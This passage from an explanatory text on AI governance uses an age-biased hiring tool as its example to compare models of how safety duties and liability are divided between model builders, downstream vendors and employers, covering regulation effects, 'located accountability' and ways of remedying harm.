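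Builder: *s* × *F* − *B*²

Downstream firm: (1 − *s*) × *F* − (*F* − *B*)²

Suppose they share revenue equally. Without regulation, each company improves safety by 0.25, because any further improvement would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Final safety is therefore 0.5. Applying the formulas to two possible rules gives these results:

| Rule | Builder's safety level | Final safety | Builder's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
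|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Downstream firm must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Builder must reach 0.5 and downstream firm 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The weak rule lowers safety because the builder knows that the downstream firm must reach 0.4 whatever the builder does. The builder can stop spending on safety, leave all the work to the downstream firm, and still collect half of the revenue. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version, whenever the two companies share revenue, some weak rule for the downstream firm alone will lower safety. A rule that demands at least the safety level the companies would have reached without regulation cannot lower it.

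Requirements for both companies can make the product safer and both companies richer. The companies could not achieve this with an informal promise, because once the builder had reached 0.5, the downstream firm would earn more by stopping at 0.75. Regulation makes the promise credible, which may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

The theory assumes that each company can predict what the other will do, and that each will either obey the rules or abandon the product. It treats safety as a single number and leaves out lawsuits by injured people. Above all, the simple version assumes that customers pay more for safer products, but employers who buy hiring tools may pay little for fairness to the applicants they reject.

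A second version adds performance, which customers may value more than safety. Laufer and colleagues simulated this version and found similar effects. In one case with three downstream firms, a rule that applied only to those firms made two of the three products less safe.

The result suggests a risk in laws like the EU's AI Act, which requires the hiring vendor to test for bias but mainly requires the model builder to document its model. If the law sets the vendor's standard too low, a builder that had planned to reduce age bias might leave the work to the vendor. The risk is smaller if the builder would have done nothing about age bias anyway, or if its other customers would still demand a fairer model.

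### Responsibility through working relationships

Some proposals focus more on what each party should do than on how to divide blame. Widder and Nafus, who interviewed AI developers about their sense of responsibility, recommend "located accountability", an idea from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. It starts with what people can see from their own position and whom they already work with. Under many ethics checklists, by contrast, a developer is meant to foresee every harm, as if she could see the whole supply chain.

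Widder and Nafus describe three ways to put this into practice. The easiest keeps the present division of labour but lets each company add what it knows to a document passed along with the model. A more demanding one strengthens the links between companies, so that customers ask their suppliers harder questions and contracts require answers. The most radical is to stop building general parts for unknown users and instead develop software with the people it will affect. In one project they cite, researchers created a patient intake form with community health workers in North Carolina, meeting weekly for 19 months and then less often for another six.

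Stronger links between companies would suit the hiring example best, and neither the vendor nor the employer would need to know the whole supply chain. Before buying the records, the vendor could ask which companies' recruiters made the interview decisions and how those companies treated older applicants. The employer could tell the vendor where it sets the cut-off and send it pass rates by age.

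But a data provider could lie, and a large model builder could ignore a small vendor's questions. Widder and Nafus acknowledge that stronger links do not fully prevent harmful uses and provide no built-in way to hear from the people harmed. A rejected applicant, for example, has no working relationship with the vendor. Some start-ups also face pressure from investors. Widder and Nafus cite a study in which AI entrepreneurs had to hide their ethics work from the venture capitalists who funded them.

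Developing the tool with older jobseekers would give them a say, and they might notice that it penalises CVs listing the discontinued office program. But a vendor with six months' money left cannot spend 19 months in meetings, so this approach would probably need public funding or a customer willing to wait.

### Stopping, correcting and paying for the harm

In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins and colleagues ask what can be done about a harm and who can do it. Recourse means stopping the harm, and repair means correcting it to return the victim to their earlier position. Reparation is compensation, and prevention is action before the harm occurs. Each response must be achievable, and the parties whose help it needs must agree or face enough pressure to comply.

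| Response | In the hiring example | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Recourse | The employer stops using the ranking | The employer |
| Repair | The vendor corrects the tool, and the employer reconsiders the people it rejected | The vendor and the employer, and perhaps the data provider |
| Reparation | The applicants receive compensation | Whichever companies agree to pay or lose in court |
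| Prevention | The vendor tests for age bias before each release | The vendor, with notice of updates from the model builder |

The structure of the market affects what victims can get. Hopkins and colleagues illustrate this with an invented hospital that uses one AI product to transcribe doctors' speech and another to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An update makes the transcription product worse at recognising some medical terms spoken in certain accents. The sepsis product relies on the transcripts, so it starts to misjudge patients' risk.

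If one company supplied both products and the hospital's records system, it could find and correct the fault more easily. But the hospital might be unable to drop only the faulty product, and the company would have little reason to admit its mistake. If there were many independent suppliers, the hospital could switch to another sepsis product, but the new one might rely on the same transcripts. An employer that changed hiring vendors could also get another tool built on the same language model.

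The analysis is conceptual. Hopkins and colleagues used information about real companies to identify the roles, but did not interview the people involved or study actual cases of compensation. They also give no formula for dividing the cost of reparation, so that still requires a rule such as negligence.

Companies can provide recourse before anyone settles on a rule for dividing responsibility. An employer that sees older applicants failing at a much higher rate can stop using the ranking the same day, before anyone knows whether the records, the model or the cut-off caused it. The longer the employer waits, the harder repair becomes, because even if it corrects an applicant's score, it cannot easily give them a job that someone else now holds.
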